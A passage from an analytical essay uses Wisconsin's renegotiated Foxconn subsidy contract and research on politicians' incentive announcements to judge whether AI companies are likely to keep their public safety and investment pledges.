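Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, promised in 2017 to spend $10 billion on a display factory in Wisconsin and employ 13,000 people there. In return, Governor Scott Walker's administration offered up to $2.85 billion in state tax credits. Local incentives and road building brought the total to more than $4 billion, according to the State of Wisconsin's *Gov. Evers Announces Renegotiated Foxconn Contract to Save Taxpayers $2.77 Billion* (2021). In June 2018, President Trump broke ground in Mount Pleasant with Walker and Foxconn's chairman, Terry Gou. The event was staged much like the Stargate announcement, but a contract made Foxconn's tax credits depend on results.

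By 2019 Foxconn employed 281 people in the state, as ENR reported. Wisconsin refused to pay it any credits under the original contract because it had not hired enough full-time workers, according to PBS Wisconsin. In April 2021 Walker's successor, Tony Evers, agreed a much smaller deal. FOX6 News' *Details of new Foxconn, Wisconsin tax credit and jobs deal* compares the two:

| | 2017 contract | 2021 contract |
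|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 13,000 | 1,454 |
| Investment | $10 billion | $672 million |
| Maximum state tax credits | $2.85 billion | $80 million |
| Maximum credits per promised job | About $219,000 | About $55,000 |
| Credits the state can recover after a default | Varying shares | 100% |

Foxconn met the new terms at first. For 2020 it had 579 eligible jobs and $266 million of investment, which earned it nearly $30 million in credits, WPR reported. At the end of 2021 it had 768 eligible jobs, 21 more than it needed to receive anything for that year, and the state awarded it $8.6 million. These figures come from the last of five annual reviews that the law required the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau to conduct. The 768 jobs were 53% of the new target for 2024 and 6% of the 13,000 that Foxconn had promised in 2017.

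The contract protected much of the public's money but did not get the factory built. If Foxconn fell short, it lost a subsidy it had not earned, so abandoning the plan cost it little beyond what it had already spent. In Schelling's terms, the state had offered a reward for success but had not made failure very damaging.

The contract did not protect the hundreds of millions of dollars that state and local governments had already spent on infrastructure for the project. Evers's claimed saving of $2.77 billion is the old maximum minus the new one. Wisconsin would have owed the old maximum only if Foxconn had kept its original promises, which looked very unlikely by 2021, so the real saving was probably much smaller.

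Still, Wisconsin knew how many jobs it was paying for, and auditors checked the state agency's work every year. The British ministry behind Stargate UK played no active part in auditing its AI pledges.

### Why politicians keep announcing

The share of American cities and states offering financial incentives to attract companies rose from 68% in 1999 to 95% in 2009, according to Texas McCombs' *Why Politicians Spend Billions on Wasteful Economic Development Incentives*. Yet most research has found that these incentives do little to change where companies invest.

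In *Incentives to pander*, Jensen and Malesky (2018) argue that politicians offer companies incentives because doing so helps them politically. A company may have chosen a state for its workers or roads, but voters cannot see whether it would have come without the subsidy, so a governor who offers one can take credit for the whole factory. If the company goes elsewhere, the offer at least shows voters that the governor tried to attract it. Jensen and Malesky support this argument with surveys of voters in the United States, Canada and Britain, and with data on how politicians in the United States, Vietnam and Russia use incentives.

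The shortfall usually comes later and attracts less attention than the announcement. Jensen and Malesky describe how the restaurant chain Applebee's moved its headquarters and 390 jobs from Kansas to Missouri in 2011, after receiving $12.9 million. The jobs soon fell to 90, and in 2015 the company left for California. By then, a politician who had celebrated the move could have left office or could blame the company.

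There is stronger evidence that politicians gain from announcing a pledge than that they escape blame if it fails. Evers campaigned on getting a better deal from Foxconn and beat Walker in November 2018, although voters had many other reasons for their choice. When the deal shrank, Evers made an announcement of his own. A failed pledge can give a second politician something to celebrate, which is good for taxpayers if the new terms are better.

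Incentives also lose their political benefit when voters hear about them as higher taxes or less money for schools, according to a Mercatus Center interview about the book. The trade-off may be harder to show voters with AI safety pledges, because the government spends almost nothing on the day of the signing, and nobody can then put a figure on the stricter law the public may be giving up.

### What carries over to AI companies

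The best-supported lesson for AI is that companies gain more from announcing a promise than they lose by missing it. This pattern appears in climate data on more than a thousand companies, and it doesn't depend on anything specific to carbon. AI companies will probably also drop targets without saying so, especially targets with distant dates. If the $500 billion promised for Stargate in January 2025 hasn't been invested by January 2029, OpenAI is unlikely to bring it up, so reporters will have to look up the original promise themselves.

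The finding that worse companies sign is less likely to apply to AI companies. The first companies to sign the White House commitments later scored better than those that joined in September. Companies with climate targets were also ahead from the start. Which companies sign seems to depend on what they want from signing, so a signature alone is poor evidence of whether a company is better or worse than its peers.

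AI companies may find it easier to keep their pledges because there are few frontier developers. Six companies signed the September 2026 accord, and reporters can follow six companies much more easily than a thousand. A large developer also bears more of the damage when a scandal hurts the whole industry, so it has more reason to behave well even if others don't. But the nuclear operators who regulated themselves successfully were not only few but barely competed, while AI companies compete fiercely. No American regulator has the standing power over AI models that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactors.

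AI also changes faster than the older industries did. A ton of carbon dioxide was the same in 2020 as in 2012, so a company that dropped its emissions target could hardly argue that the measure had become obsolete. An AI company can often make that argument. Anthropic, for example, found that its quick biology tests no longer settled whether a model was dangerous, and keeping a promise tied to an outdated test would protect nobody. Honest companies therefore have a good reason to revise their pledges, but others can use the same reason as an excuse.

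AI models are also much harder to inspect than factory emissions. King and Lenox could do their study only because federal law made plants report their emissions, and they thought similar work would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable record going back to before the pledges. If follow-through was weak where outsiders could measure it, there is little reason to expect better from AI companies where outsiders can't, though weak follow-through will be harder to prove.

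AI companies might do better, mainly because of their employees. None of these studies measures pressure from staff, and a chemical company could probably replace a plant manager who objected to its emissions more easily than an AI company could replace a leading researcher. AI staff can also see things that outsiders can't. Departing employees helped expose OpenAI's failure to give its safety team the computing power it had promised, though too late for the team to get it. But many employees own shares in their companies, so a delay that makes a model safer may cost them money.
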